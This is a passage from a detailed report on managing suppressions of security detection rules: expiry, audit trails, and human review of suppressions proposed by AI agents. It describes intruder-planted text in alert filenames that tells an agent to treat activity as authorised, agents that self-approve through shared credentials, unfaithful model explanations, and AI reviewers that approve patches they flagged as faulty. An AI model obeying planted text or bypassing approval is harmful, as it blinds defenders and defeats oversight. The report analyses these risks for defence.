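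*Provably Secure Networks* (2017) describes a comparable check on a live firewall, the main one of a university research group, where one rule appeared to be unnecessary. The group changed the rule so that it only logged matching traffic, saw no match for months and judged that it could remove the rule. This is stronger evidence than a lack of matches alone, because the group had already reached the same conclusion by analysing the rules.

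### Review flags at Expel and WithSecure

Some products label suppressions by status, but the labels can be misread. Expel shows active suppressions in green, expired ones in grey and those marked "needs review" in red. "Needs review" means that a new suppression is waiting for an Expel analyst to check it before it takes effect, not that an old one is due to be reconsidered.

Expel's customers can see these suppressions but cannot change them. A customer who disagrees with one has to send Expel a link to it and ask for a change. Some suppressions apply to every customer, so the person best placed to notice that the reason for one no longer applies at their company may not know it exists. Customers could deal with this by reading the list regularly and asking Expel about any entry they can't explain.

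WithSecure, a Finnish security company, displays a banner in its portal on each suppression rule that nobody has updated for more than 30 or 90 days. After 90 days, another banner appears at the top of the page with a link to all the outdated rules. WithSecure advises reviewers to confirm the original reason for each rule, tighten its conditions, look for overlaps, and disable rules that are no longer necessary. It also keeps the incidents that its suppressions close, so reviewers can examine them.

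The banner measures the time since the rule was last updated, not last reviewed, so it might disappear after someone corrects a spelling mistake in the description or remain after a careful review that changes nothing. WithSecure also acknowledges that the portal has no built-in way to check whether a suppression still matches the alerts it was written for.

More importantly, nothing happens if the team ignores the banner. The suppression works the same on day 91 as on day 89. A reminder may help a conscientious team, but a team too busy to respond will soon accumulate unanswered banners.

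### Expiry compared with calendar review

Many organisations already review their firewall rules on a schedule, and detection teams could do the same with suppressions, which have similar problems. People add a firewall rule when an application needs a connection, and later nobody is sure whether the application still needs it. The firewall in *Provably Secure Networks* grew from about 2,800 rules in 2013 to about 4,000 in 2014.

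Vigilance Security Magazine's *The Life and Times of a Firewall Policy Rule* recommends giving each firewall rule a documented purpose, a named owner and an expiry date. It also recommends that administrators regularly look for expired rules and ask their owners to recertify them.

There is little measured evidence on whether regular reviews or expiry dates help. TechRadar's *Is your company firewall up to scratch?* reports that 60 per cent of enterprise firewalls failed high-severity checks as soon as FireMon evaluated them. FireMon sells firewall management software, so it has an interest in the result. The figure suggests ordinary practice leaves many firewalls in poor condition, but it does not compare organisations that hold regular reviews with those that don't, or show whether expiry dates would have helped.

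The case for automatic expiry is also stronger for suppressions than for firewall rules. A firewall rule that expires too early may stop an application from working and lose the business money, whereas a suppression that expires too early usually causes only some unnecessary alerts. A security team can therefore let suppressions lapse by default, provided it has dealt with any automated responses to those alerts.

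Expiry differs from calendar review mainly in that it takes effect even when people do nothing. A suppression ends on its expiry date even if the team ignores the date, whereas postponing an annual review leaves every suppression in force. Once the suppression ends, its alerts soon attract attention, which restores the prompt to review it that an exclusion normally removes.

At ten minutes each, reviewing 643 suppressions once a year would take about 107 hours, while making 40 expiry decisions a month would take 80 hours a year. Expiry might not save time in later years, because annual reviews would get shorter if the first one removed many old suppressions. But it splits the work into small monthly pieces, each with a deadline.

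Calendar review is better at finding problems that involve several suppressions. Someone who renews exclusions one at a time might approve 15 reasonable ones on the same rule without noticing that together they hide most of what it detects. In a yearly review, reviewers could read all of each rule's exclusions together, starting with those that are broad and easy for an intruder to satisfy. They would also catch suppressions with no expiry date, including those that came with public rules or a vendor's defaults.

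None of the main studies of how detection rules change tested whether expiry improves detection. Dhananjeyan and U recommend expiry or review dates, but the repository they studied had none, and they did not try them out. Neither Long and Evans nor Vermeer and colleagues tested expiry in a working security team. Hu and colleagues make a similar but untested suggestion that programming tools could show developers their suppressed warnings again after a certain time. The case for expiry rests on the arithmetic and on evidence that people seldom return to old exclusions unprompted.

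### Returning noise and automatic renewal

Expiry can bring back noise the team has already dealt with. If the backup exclusion lapses because its owner is on holiday, analysts will get 13 pointless alerts a night. They may lose patience and disable the whole rule, which would leave the company worse off than if the exclusion had never expired.

Most suppressions that lapse for good reason should cause little noise, because the activity behind them has stopped. Missed renewals cause the problems. It helps to send the expiry warning to a team as well as a named owner, and to set expiry for a weekday morning, when someone can respond. A team can also throttle the returning alerts. If the shadow-copy rule raises at most one alert a day for each machine and program, the lapsed backup exclusion produces two alerts a day, which is enough for someone to notice without crowding out other alerts.

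Teams should also stagger expiry dates. If a team adds a 90-day term to all its old suppressions on the same afternoon, several hundred will come up for decision together three months later, too many for anyone to read properly. It would be better to spread the first expiry dates over a year, with the riskiest suppressions early.

A harder problem is that an owner who receives several renewal requests a week may approve them all without reviewing them, especially if refusing means more alerts and approving takes one click. The suppressions then last as long as before, but the records make it look as if someone has reconsidered each one, whereas a permanent exclusion is at least easy to recognise as permanent.

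Datadog lets every user edit suppressions by default, so anyone who finds the alerts annoying could postpone the expiry date by several years. A team that relies on expiry should limit who can change the date and treat any extension as a renewal.

The renewal form can also require the owner to check what the suppression has been hiding. It could list five recent hidden matches, picked by software, with a field for the backup job that caused each one. An owner who knows the system can fill these in from the job log in a few minutes. If nobody can explain the matches, the team has a good reason to let the suppression lapse.

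Managers should also track the share of suppressions the team renews. A rate close to 100 per cent may mean the suppressions are sound and their terms are too short, or that people are approving renewals without reading them. A second analyst can find out which by taking a dozen recently renewed suppressions and investigating their hidden matches from scratch.

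## What must the audit trail record, especially when a model made the change?

An audit trail should let someone work out, months later, which suppressions were in force at a given moment, who proposed, approved and applied each one, and which matches it hid. If a language model drafted the change, the trail should also record the model's version, its instructions, the material it read and the tools it used. The model's own explanation is worth keeping too, but someone has to check that claim against the rest of the record.

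### Working back from a missed attack

Suppose that on 14 May the company with the backup program discovers that an intruder deleted the shadow copies on one of its file servers at 2.40 a.m. on 9 April. The shadow-copy rule raised no alert. The investigator wants to know which suppressions were in force then, how long they had been in place, who authorised them and what else they hid.

The current settings may not help, because someone could have narrowed or removed an exclusion since April. Each entry therefore needs the full condition before and after the change, and a permanent identifier for the rule. SigmaHQ gives every rule an ID that never changes, and Dhananjeyan and U tracked rules by that ID rather than by file path because maintainers rename files. If the condition refers to a device group or a shared list, the trail must also show what the group or list contained that night.

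The entry needs the time at which the change took effect in the monitoring system, which can be hours after its approval. A version of an exclusion was in force at time $t$ if

$$t_{\text{applied}}\le t<t_{\text{ended}}$$

The investigator runs this test on every version of every exclusion, so the system should record each change as a new entry. If it stores only a "last edited" date, each edit overwrites the one before and the earlier versions can't be tested. With the full history, the investigator might find that an exclusion first covered one server and that someone added another a week before the attack, which would be a lead.

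The audit trail should record the proposer and approver of each change, with a link to the justification. It should also include refused proposals, because if one engineer refused an exclusion in February and another approved it in March, the investigator will want to talk to both.

The entry should link to the exclusion's stored matches and backtest to show what it hid. It should also preserve the list of overlapping rules that the approver saw, because that list can change. On 29 April 2026, SigmaHQ's maintainers relabelled their rules to match a new version of ATT&CK, which had renamed one of its main categories and split off part of it. Anyone who recalculated coverage by category in May could get a different result from the approver's in March. Dhananjeyan and U point out that people also fail to record whether an attacker could deliberately meet an exclusion's conditions, so the entry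 below has a line for that.

```yaml
entry: 1042
suppression: SUP-317
event: applied
rule: R-88, version 14 (shadow-copy library loaded)
measure: exclusion in the rule's query
condition_before: none
condition_after: >
  Image = 'C:\Program Files\ExampleBackup\agent.exe'
  AND User = 'CORP\svc-backup'
  AND Computer IN ('FS-01', 'FS-02')
proposed: 2026-03-09 10:12 UTC, A. Rahman (analyst)
approved: 2026-03-09 15:40 UTC, L. Costa (detection engineer)
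applied: 2026-03-10 06:00 UTC, deployment service
expires: 2026-06-08 06:00 UTC
justification: ticket 5521 (job log, signature, owner's confirmation)
backtest: removes 400 of 500 alerts from the last 30 days (BT-902)
attacker_needs: control of agent.exe under svc-backup on FS-01 or FS-02
other_coverage: R-91, which has no exclusion for agent.exe
hidden_matches: store HM-317, kept until 2027-06-08
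previous_entry_hash: (fingerprint of entry 1041)
```

The investigator can tell from this entry that the exclusion was in force on 9 April and would have hidden the deletion if the intruder had used the backup program under its own account. The next step is to search the stored matches for one at about 2.40 a.m. that the backup job log doesn't explain.

### Version control and the product's own log

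A team that practises detection as code already has much of the audit trail, because each saved change to a rule file includes an author, a date, a message and the exact lines that changed. A product's own change log records different information.

| What the investigator wants to know | Version-control history | Product's change log |
|---|---|---|
| The exact change | Yes | Depends on the product |
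| The reason | If the author wrote one | If the product asks for one |
| Who approved it | Usually on the hosting service's review page, not in the history itself | If the product handles approvals |
| When it took effect | No, only when someone saved or merged it | Yes |
| Changes made directly in the console | No | Yes, if the product logs that route |

When Roth excluded `taskhostw.exe`, the "modified" date inside the rule stayed the same, so a team that relied on that date would have missed the edit. The author's name can also be unreliable, because Git, the most widely used version-control system, accepts whatever name the author types. The name is good evidence only if the hosting service ties it to a login or the author signs the change cryptographically.

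Version control also misses exclusions that a rule reads from somewhere else. In *What methods are you using to do your Splunk Enterprise Security Incident*, an old question on Splunk's user forum, aaronandshag describes trying to quieten a rule with a separate file of domains to ignore. Adding a domain to such a file narrows the rule without changing its text, so the file needs its own change history.

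A reply in the same thread describes how changes to suppressions could go unlogged in versions 4.0 to 4.5 of Splunk's security product, which are long out of date. After an upgrade, the page that listed suppressions showed only 30 of the user's 300 or so, though the rest still hid alerts. The user could find them all on a general settings page called "Event types", but the suppression audit log didn't record changes made there. Until Splunk fixed the list in version 4.5.1, users without a workaround had to manage most of their suppressions on that settings page.

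The equivalent list in version 8.0 shows each suppression's description, start time, expiry and status, but not who created or approved it. Splunk still directs users to "Event types" to delete a suppression. Splunk doesn't say in those instructions whether the audit log records the deletion, but a team can find out in a few minutes by creating a harmless suppression, deleting it and searching the log.

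### Comparing the log with the live system

A team can find changes that bypassed the log by comparing the log with the live suppressions. Each night, a program exports every live suppression, works out from the log which ones should be live, and reports any that appear in only one of the two lists or whose conditions differ.

Comparing only totals can hide discrepancies between the log and the live system. If the log shows 118 live suppressions and the system has 121, the difference could be five unrecorded additions and two missing suppressions. The missing suppressions may only mean that a deployment failed, but someone should explain the additions the same day.

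The export has to come from the stored configuration, not from the page analysts see. In the Splunk case, an export limited to 30 entries would have made about 270 working suppressions appear to be missing. The export also has to include everything that can suppress an alert, such as shared exception lists, lookup files, automation rules and the vendor's defaults.

A nightly comparison can still miss a short-lived change. If someone adds an exclusion at 1 a.m. and removes it at 1.40, a check at 6 a.m. won't find it. Hourly checks would catch more of these changes, and the product's own log may record some of the ones they miss.

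### Making later alterations visible

An intruder who can edit the log could simply delete the awkward entry. An append-only log accepts new entries and provides no way to change old ones, although whoever administers the underlying storage may still be able to. Linking the entries with hashes makes such changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before:

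$$h_n=H(e_n\,\|\,h_{n-1})$$

Here $e_n$ is the content of entry $n$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. If someone edits entry 1042 to add a third server, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 1043. To conceal the edit, the person would have to recalculate entry 1043 and every entry after it.

Someone who alters a log entry can quickly recalculate the hashes that follow it, so the team should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the log's administrators can't change, such as an outside auditor's system. The copy also reveals when someone has deleted the newest entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. If the company sends a hash once a day, an intruder can tamper with at most a day's entries unnoticed. Git links commits in much the same way, so a rewritten history conflicts with the copies on engineers' machines.

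*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, mentions several other methods for different levels of trust. One is a Merkle tree, in which software combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. An auditor can then verify one entry among a million with about 20 hashes. Another is to store hashes on a blockchain, which is probably excessive for a company that only has to satisfy its own auditors.

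Hashes reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was false to begin with or whether someone changed a suppression without recording it. The comparison with the live system is therefore still necessary.

### Who made the change when an AI agent was involved

Suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use software tools, drafts the backup exclusion after Rahman closes a case as harmless. The agent proposes the change, Costa approves it and the deployment service applies it. Each has a separate account, so the audit entry shows which of them took each step.

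If the agent works through Rahman's account instead, Rahman appears in the log as the proposer, and the investigator can't tell whether Rahman studied the alerts or never saw the draft. The problem is worse if Rahman's account can also approve changes, because the agent could propose the exclusion under its own name and approve it under Rahman's. Software that requires two different accounts would accept this, even though no person had looked at the exclusion.

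People often share their own login details with agents because it is the quickest way to get them working, according to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they later deny it. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives the example of an agent that uses an engineer's credentials to make unapproved changes to live systems, and the logs show only the identity they share.

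The coalition recommends that every agent have its own identity and permissions. When an agent acts for a person, the digital token it presents should name both. In the format the coalition describes, `sub` identifies the person and `act.sub` the agent. For the backup exclusion, Rahman's name in `sub` would show only that Rahman asked for the work. Any approval of the result belongs in a separate field with its own timestamp.

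Some teams may use one model to review another's drafts. The coalition allows cooperating agents to share an account, but that would be a mistake here because the log would not show which agent proposed the exclusion and which reviewed it. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of research on managing multi-agent systems, recommends a separate trail for each role. Auditors could then notice, for instance, that a reviewing agent consistently approves work that another agent had marked as doubtful.

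### What else to keep about the model's work

The example entry would need these additions if an agent had drafted the exclusion:

| What to keep | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model's name and exact version | Find every other suppression that a faulty version proposed |
| Its instructions, including standing ones | See whether someone told it to reduce the number of alerts |
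| The alerts and documents it read, as they were then | Check whether they support the exclusion, and look for planted text |
| The tools it called, with inputs and results | Check whether it really consulted the backup job log |
| All test results and discarded drafts | See whether it tried ten versions until one passed |
| The exact text that the approver saw and the text that took effect | Confirm that they are the same |

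Planted text is a particular danger in this job because the agent reads alerts containing filenames and commands that intruders chose. A filename could contain an instruction to treat the activity as an authorised backup. If the audit trail keeps only the agent's summary of the alerts, the investigator may never see the instruction.

The audit trail should also record the model's version. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker could replace an approved model while the agent keeps its credentials and keeps running. It suggests a signed record of the approved code and model, which software checks before allowing high-impact actions. A team that rents a model from a supplier usually can't inspect the model's files, but it can at least record the version the supplier reports for each request. Rerunning the model later can't replace a record because the same model can give a different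 answer to the same alerts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar list for agents in general: inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The rejected plans could be very useful when reviewing a suppression. If the agent wrote an exclusion for two servers and then replaced it with one for every server, a reviewer should ask why.

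The software that runs the agent should write these records, so that they don't depend on the agent's account of its work. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, would cryptographically sign each tool call and decision so that the agent could not alter the record afterwards. In the design in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), the software writes one entry before each action and another when the action finishes or fails, so an interrupted attempt also leaves a trace.

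The connection between the agent and its tools may not produce this record automatically. Many agents connect through the Model Context Protocol. As Duraphe points out in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. One solution is to send every tool call through a gateway that logs it.

All the entries for one draft should share an identifier, because each step can look harmless alone. *Agent Flight Recorder* treats the sequence of actions as the source of harm. An agent might read ten alerts, consult an internal page that lists authorised software, run a backtest and submit an exclusion. These steps look harmless until the investigator notices that an intruder had added a program to that page the day before.

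### Why the model's explanation is only a claim

Suppose the agent explains that it compared all 400 alerts with the backup job log and that every one matched. An investigator can check this against the tool records, which show whether the agent opened the log and for which nights, and can repeat the comparison. If the agent opened the log for only one night, the explanation is false, even if the exclusion is sensible.

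It is much harder to establish that the model proposed the exclusion because of the comparison. A model writes its explanation the same way it writes other text, and may leave out something that influenced the draft. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and found that models that used a hint usually didn't mention it in their written reasoning. In a security centre, the unmentioned influence could be instructions that push the model to cut alert numbers, or text in an intruder's filename.

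*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* recommends recording the model's chain of reasoning to preserve why it acted. The reasoning is worth recording, but "stated reason" would be a safer name for the field. The approver should be able to justify the exclusion from the job log, the owner's confirmation and the test results, without the model's explanation. Asking the model weeks later is unlikely to help because, unless it has kept some memory of the work, it will compose a new explanation from records the investigator already has.

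### Standards for agent records

No finished standard covers all this yet. In February 2026 NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. One proposed use covers agents that analyse security data and then recommend or take action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to produce a practical guide.

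Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is at an earlier stage. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. It would connect what a user wanted, what authority the user delegated and what the agent did, because existing logs often record these as isolated events or not at all. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject in July 2026, then held an exploratory one in November. According to the agenda, this was not a meeting of a working group, the kind of group that writes IETF standards.

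A security team can start recording the additional details before either body acts. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests storing them in the extension fields of existing log formats until those formats officially support them. The team may have to rename some fields later, but if it waits, it can't recover the details it didn't record.

### Privacy, retention and access

A detailed trail reveals a lot about people. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that linking an agent's activity to a person can expose what the person was trying to achieve as well as what they did. An analyst might ask an agent whether a colleague's late-night logins are legitimate, and the trail would keep the question, the colleague's name and the login times long after the logins were found to be legitimate. Flanagan also notes that it is often possible to confirm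 an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. The main log could therefore identify people by staff number, with names in a separate table that only a few investigators can open.

Tool records can also contain passwords and access keys. NIST notes that people often leave such credentials unprotected in logs, so the logging software should remove them before it writes an entry.

The basic entry has to outlast the suppression. If a company's exclusions last as long as SigmaHQ's and it deletes audit entries after one year, it will lose the entries that explain many of its active exclusions. A sensible minimum is to keep each entry for the life of the suppression plus however far back the company might need to investigate an attack. The alerts and documents a model read take up more space and contain more personal information, so the company may want to delete them sooner, but an investigator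 could then no longer check what the model read.

Removing a name from an old entry breaks the hash chain. To be able to delete personal details without breaking it, the team can store them outside the chain and put only a random reference number in the linked entry.

The log also shows where the company's detection has gaps. Anyone who reads entry 1042 can learn which program, account and servers to use to avoid the shadow-copy rule, and can see from the line on overlapping rules which other rules might still catch them. Few people should be able to search the whole log, and the system should record each search. Analysts still need to see the exclusions on a rule they are investigating, or they may take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing happened. A company that monitors several customers should keep their logs separate, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends.

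The same limits should apply to AI agents. An agent that drafts exclusions has good reason to look up existing ones for the same rule, to avoid duplicates. But it also reads text that intruders can write, and an intruder could plant an instruction there that asks for the rest of the list.

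## Can people still review suppressions when a model proposes them in large numbers?

People can carefully review a few dozen proposed suppressions a month, but several hundred would be more than a full-time job for one person. At 400 proposals a month, with 90-day terms, approvals and renewals take about 200 hours a month. Experiments also suggest that reviewers are especially likely to miss a model's mistake when it judges something harmless, and the model makes that judgment in every suppression it proposes. Requiring approval still stops some bad proposals, so how a team uses its reviewers' time matters a lot.

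### What people approve in current products

Panther's *Detection Engine*, a product page, describes a process that relies on detection as code. When an alert is a false positive, Panther's AI finds the rule responsible and proposes a change, with the altered lines, a plain-language explanation and test results. The change takes effect only after a person approves it. Panther claims that Docker cut its false positives by 85 per cent and that Infoblox cut its tuning time by 70 per cent. Neither figure measures whether the changed rules still detect the attacks they detected before.

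The approval step covers rule changes but not individual alerts. Computer Weekly's *Panther AI SOC platform ‘closes loop’ on security Ops* reports that Panther's agents automatically close alerts when they are highly confident that the activity is harmless. SiliconANGLE's *Panther rolls out AI SOC Platform with agents that learn and improve* (2026) reports that the outcome of every investigation feeds into rule tuning. If those outcomes include the agents' own closures, the engineer who reviews a proposed exclusion may be the first person to look at the alerts behind it.

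*An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes a government pilot in which one model writes detection rules and another attacks them in a laboratory. Analysts approve or modify the results before anyone merges them. The pilot's test case produced eight new rules, and the centre is now using the same techniques to turn confirmed false positives into tuning recommendations.

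The centre published one of the rules, which raises an alert when an SSH client, a program for logging in to remote machines, starts a command shell. The rule excludes harmless commands such as `umask`, which sets file permissions. But the exclusion checks only how the command begins, so it appears to cover any longer command that starts with `umask` and then does something else. A reviewer who read only the explanation, that the filter removes noise from session setup, would miss this.

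Elastic's security team, which uses the company's own products, has an AI agent write a report on each case. In one field, the agent suggests an improvement to the detection rule or states that none is needed. Analysts can click a Slack button, "Close Case: AI Correct", which assigns the case to them, fills in the closure notes and closes it. A related pipeline closes some alerts that no analyst has seen. It first runs up to 16 fixed queries to look for known harmless explanations, and an agent then closes any remaining alerts that it judges, with high confidence, to be false positives. Each closure affects only one alert, but the team handles tens of thousands of alerts a month, so a repeated mistake could hide as much as a bad exclusion.

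### Instructions in plain language

Red Canary, which monitors other companies' systems, asks customers to describe in ordinary language what they don't want to hear about. Red Canary's *Customizations* explains that AI agents first check whether an instruction is appropriate and clear enough to act on. Once the instruction is active, another agent consults it when evaluating any threat classified as "Suspicious Activity", and suppresses the threat if the instruction justifies that. People therefore review the instruction and don't have to review each suppression. In *The key of AI*, on the company's blog, Straka claims that early customers saw up to 80 per cent fewer false positives in identity-related detections.

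A reviewer can work out exactly which events an ordinary exclusion matches, because its conditions give the same answer every time. With a plain-language instruction, a model decides whether each threat matches. Red Canary's *Configure Customizations* (2026) includes an example instruction to ignore sign-ins from unusual places if the device is registered and passes the company's access checks, followed by a note that travel to Europe and India is very common. The instruction would cover such a sign-in from Brazil, but the note might lead the agent to treat it as suspicious. The answer could also change with a new version of the model or other details of the case, so a reviewer can't determine from the instruction alone what it will match.

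The practical way to find an instruction's scope is to see what the agent does with it. Red Canary doesn't apply new instructions to threats it has already published, so customers can't test one on those threats. Red Canary's *Manage Suppressed Threats* describes a setting that notifies customers each time the agent suppresses a threat, so they can read every case for the first few weeks. The agent explains each suppression and links to the instruction it used. Without that setting, someone has to look for suppressed threats, because they don't appear in notifications or reports by default.

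Red Canary also drafts instructions from customers' comments. In its example, a customer explains that staff may use Zoom from personal devices, even over a VPN, and that the company's conditional access policy had allowed the sign-in. The suggested instruction suppresses threats about Zoom sign-ins from unmanaged devices, including over unknown VPNs, but omits the access policy, which was part of the reason the activity was harmless. An administrator who compares the two texts can spot the omission, but may not compare them if fifty suggestions are waiting.

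Another example instruction suppresses any threat whose main process is named "BlackBear", because the company uses that program only for tests. An intruder can give a program any name, so the instruction fails the anchor test. Red Canary limits the damage a bad instruction can do. The agent publishes a threat unless an instruction justifies suppressing it, and the agent can't suppress threats classified as malicious software. Red Canary may also override an instruction. However, an instruction's settings don't include an end date.

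### Burkett's pipeline

David Burkett, a researcher at Corelight Labs, proposes removing the person from most of the process. Ballmer (2026) describes the design in *Agentic AI Security*, on the blog of LimaCharlie, a vendor whose software the design uses. Specialised agents read a threat report, write rules and deploy them. Software then simulates the attack to see whether the rules fire. There is a check between stages, and new agents that haven't seen the first agent's reasoning look for its mistakes. An agent can disable a rule that floods the queue with false positives.

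This is an untested design, and Ballmer gives no results. Some practitioners see this approach as progress, and infosecb's *The Maturity Matrix* places continuous AI-driven tuning one level above tuning that needs human approval. The checks are concrete, since a rule either fires in the simulation or doesn't. But disabling a rule is the broadest kind of suppression, and Burkett's trigger for doing so is based only on noise. Before disabling a rule, the pipeline could repeat the simulated attack without it and see whether any other rule fires.

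The independent checking agents may also be less reliable than they sound. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, including 16 for which it named the defect in its review. It may have accepted those 16 because it treated the affected behaviour as outside the task's requirements. A pipeline that uses checking agents should therefore stop when one of them describes a problem, even if that agent ultimately approves.

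### Two hundred hours a month

A busy centre could plausibly receive 400 proposed suppressions a month. Elastic illustrates its savings with an agent that closes 5,000 of 10,000 monthly alerts. If 8 per cent of those closures led to a draft exclusion, there would be 400 drafts a month.

Suppose reviewers approve all of them for 90 days and renew half at the end of each term. Each suppression then comes up for an expiry decision twice on average, as it did for the team that added 20 a month, so 800 expiry decisions fall due monthly on top of the 400 approvals:

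$$(400+800)\times 10\text{ minutes}=12{,}000\text{ minutes}=200\text{ hours}$$

The work takes about a year to build up. Treating 90 days as three months gives these monthly figures:

| Time since the agent started | New proposals | Expiry decisions | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | 400 | 0 | 67 |
| Months 4 to 6 | 400 | 400 | 133 |
| Months 7 to 9 | 400 | 600 | 167 |
| Months 10 to 12 | 400 | 700 | 183 |
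| Long run | 400 | 800 | 200 |

A three-month trial would therefore show only a third of the eventual load. If the team renews 90 per cent of its suppressions instead of half, the long-run load is 733 hours. Refusing a proposal also avoids the two later decisions, so a team that refuses a quarter of the 400 needs about 167 hours.

If the team has only 40 hours a month for this work, each decision gets two minutes. That is long enough to read the condition but not to open the backup job log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can check. Reviewers start to trust the output and approve requests by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

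### When the machine's verdict is "harmless"

The closest experiment to this kind of review is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI, and another saw an AI agent's verdict on each email with a short reason. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in every queue, a harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and a malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict.

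| Planted mistake | Wrong answers without AI | Wrong answers after seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email, verdict "malicious" | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious email, verdict "not malicious" | 17% | 46% |

The first difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57), but the second is very unlikely to be (p = 0.001). Analysts apparently checked the agent's verdict when it labelled activity malicious, but often accepted it without checking when it labelled activity benign.

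The analysts had some reason to accept the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, because Bono had told them that 95 per cent were correct. They also got 86 per cent of the emails that the agent had rightly cleared right, compared with 65 per cent without AI. The order of the queue may explain part of the gap on the planted emails, because everything the agent had cleared came after everything it had flagged.

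Bono concludes that analysts needn't see the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. That may be sensible for single emails, but a mistaken suppression repeats the error for as long as it is in force. The analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54 per cent of the planted attacks, all of which would have passed without their review.

The size of the effect varies a lot between tasks and people. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an estimated 18.2 per cent of participants from the general public and 8.3 per cent of West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They dropped a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7 per cent), and corrected a mistake after good advice in 29. Time pressure didn't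 make them drop correct judgements more often, but it was associated with larger errors. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with Bono's 46 per cent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Reviewers could similarly approve bad suppressions if refusing a proposal takes more work than approving it.

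### Evidence from reviewers of AI-written code

Reviewing an exclusion in a rule file resembles reviewing any other code change, and people say they are stricter with changes written by AI agents. In a survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 43.9 per cent said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4 per cent for a human-written one.

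Records of actual reviews are less reassuring. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI-written changes, carried out by 400 people during 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June.

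Approvals may have risen because reviewers grew careless or because the code improved, since the AI agents were also updated that year. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to less effort, but reviewers also have less to comment on when they find fewer faults. The data don't include code quality, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on GitHub and found less review where people used agents heavily. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI, but below 30 per cent of changes from people running fleets of agents. The overall difference between AI and other changes disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors, so the problem may lie with a few very productive accounts.

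Telling reviewers that a model wrote a change doesn't seem to help much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software engineers as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled parts for longer but didn't inspect them more thoroughly. The study didn't score how many faults they found. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 385 developers accepted wrong changes. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong changes when the code was more complex. A team could therefore send any exclusion with a long or complicated condition back to the agent to simplify before a person sees it.

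None of these studies involved suppressions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias in this kind of code review as future work.

### Elastic's rise from 60 to 92 per cent

Elastic reports that its agents' verdicts now match the reason the analyst chose when closing the case 92 per cent of the time, up from about 60 per cent. The improvement followed changes to what the agents read, including each rule's investigation guide and recent closed cases. Elastic did not change the model.

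That figure measures agreement, and analysts could see the verdict before choosing. When it was 60 per cent, analysts had largely stopped reading the agents' summaries, so their decisions were fairly independent. Now they read the summaries and can agree with one click. Elastic added the one-click button after the other changes and doesn't say how many of the matching cases analysts closed with it. If analysts behave like those in Bono's experiment, some of their agreement with harmless verdicts comes from having seen the verdict first.

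Analysts' mistakes can also influence the agents. Elastic instructs the agents to treat analysts' past closures as correct, so if analysts have wrongly closed a certain kind of alert for a month, an agent that does the same will score well.

High agreement is also easy to achieve when most alerts are harmless. Elastic mentions a rule that fires 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that called all 50 false positives would agree with a perfect analyst 96 per cent of the time but miss both true positives. Elastic's agents plainly do more than dismiss every alert, but a single agreement percentage can't show how often they miss attacks.

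Elastic could find out more by hiding the verdict on a random sample of cases until the analyst has chosen a closure reason, then reporting agreement separately for real and false alarms. This would still test only verdicts on alerts, not suppressions. An agent can correctly attribute an alert to a backup and still write an exclusion that covers all of `C:\Program Files\`.

### What approval is still good for

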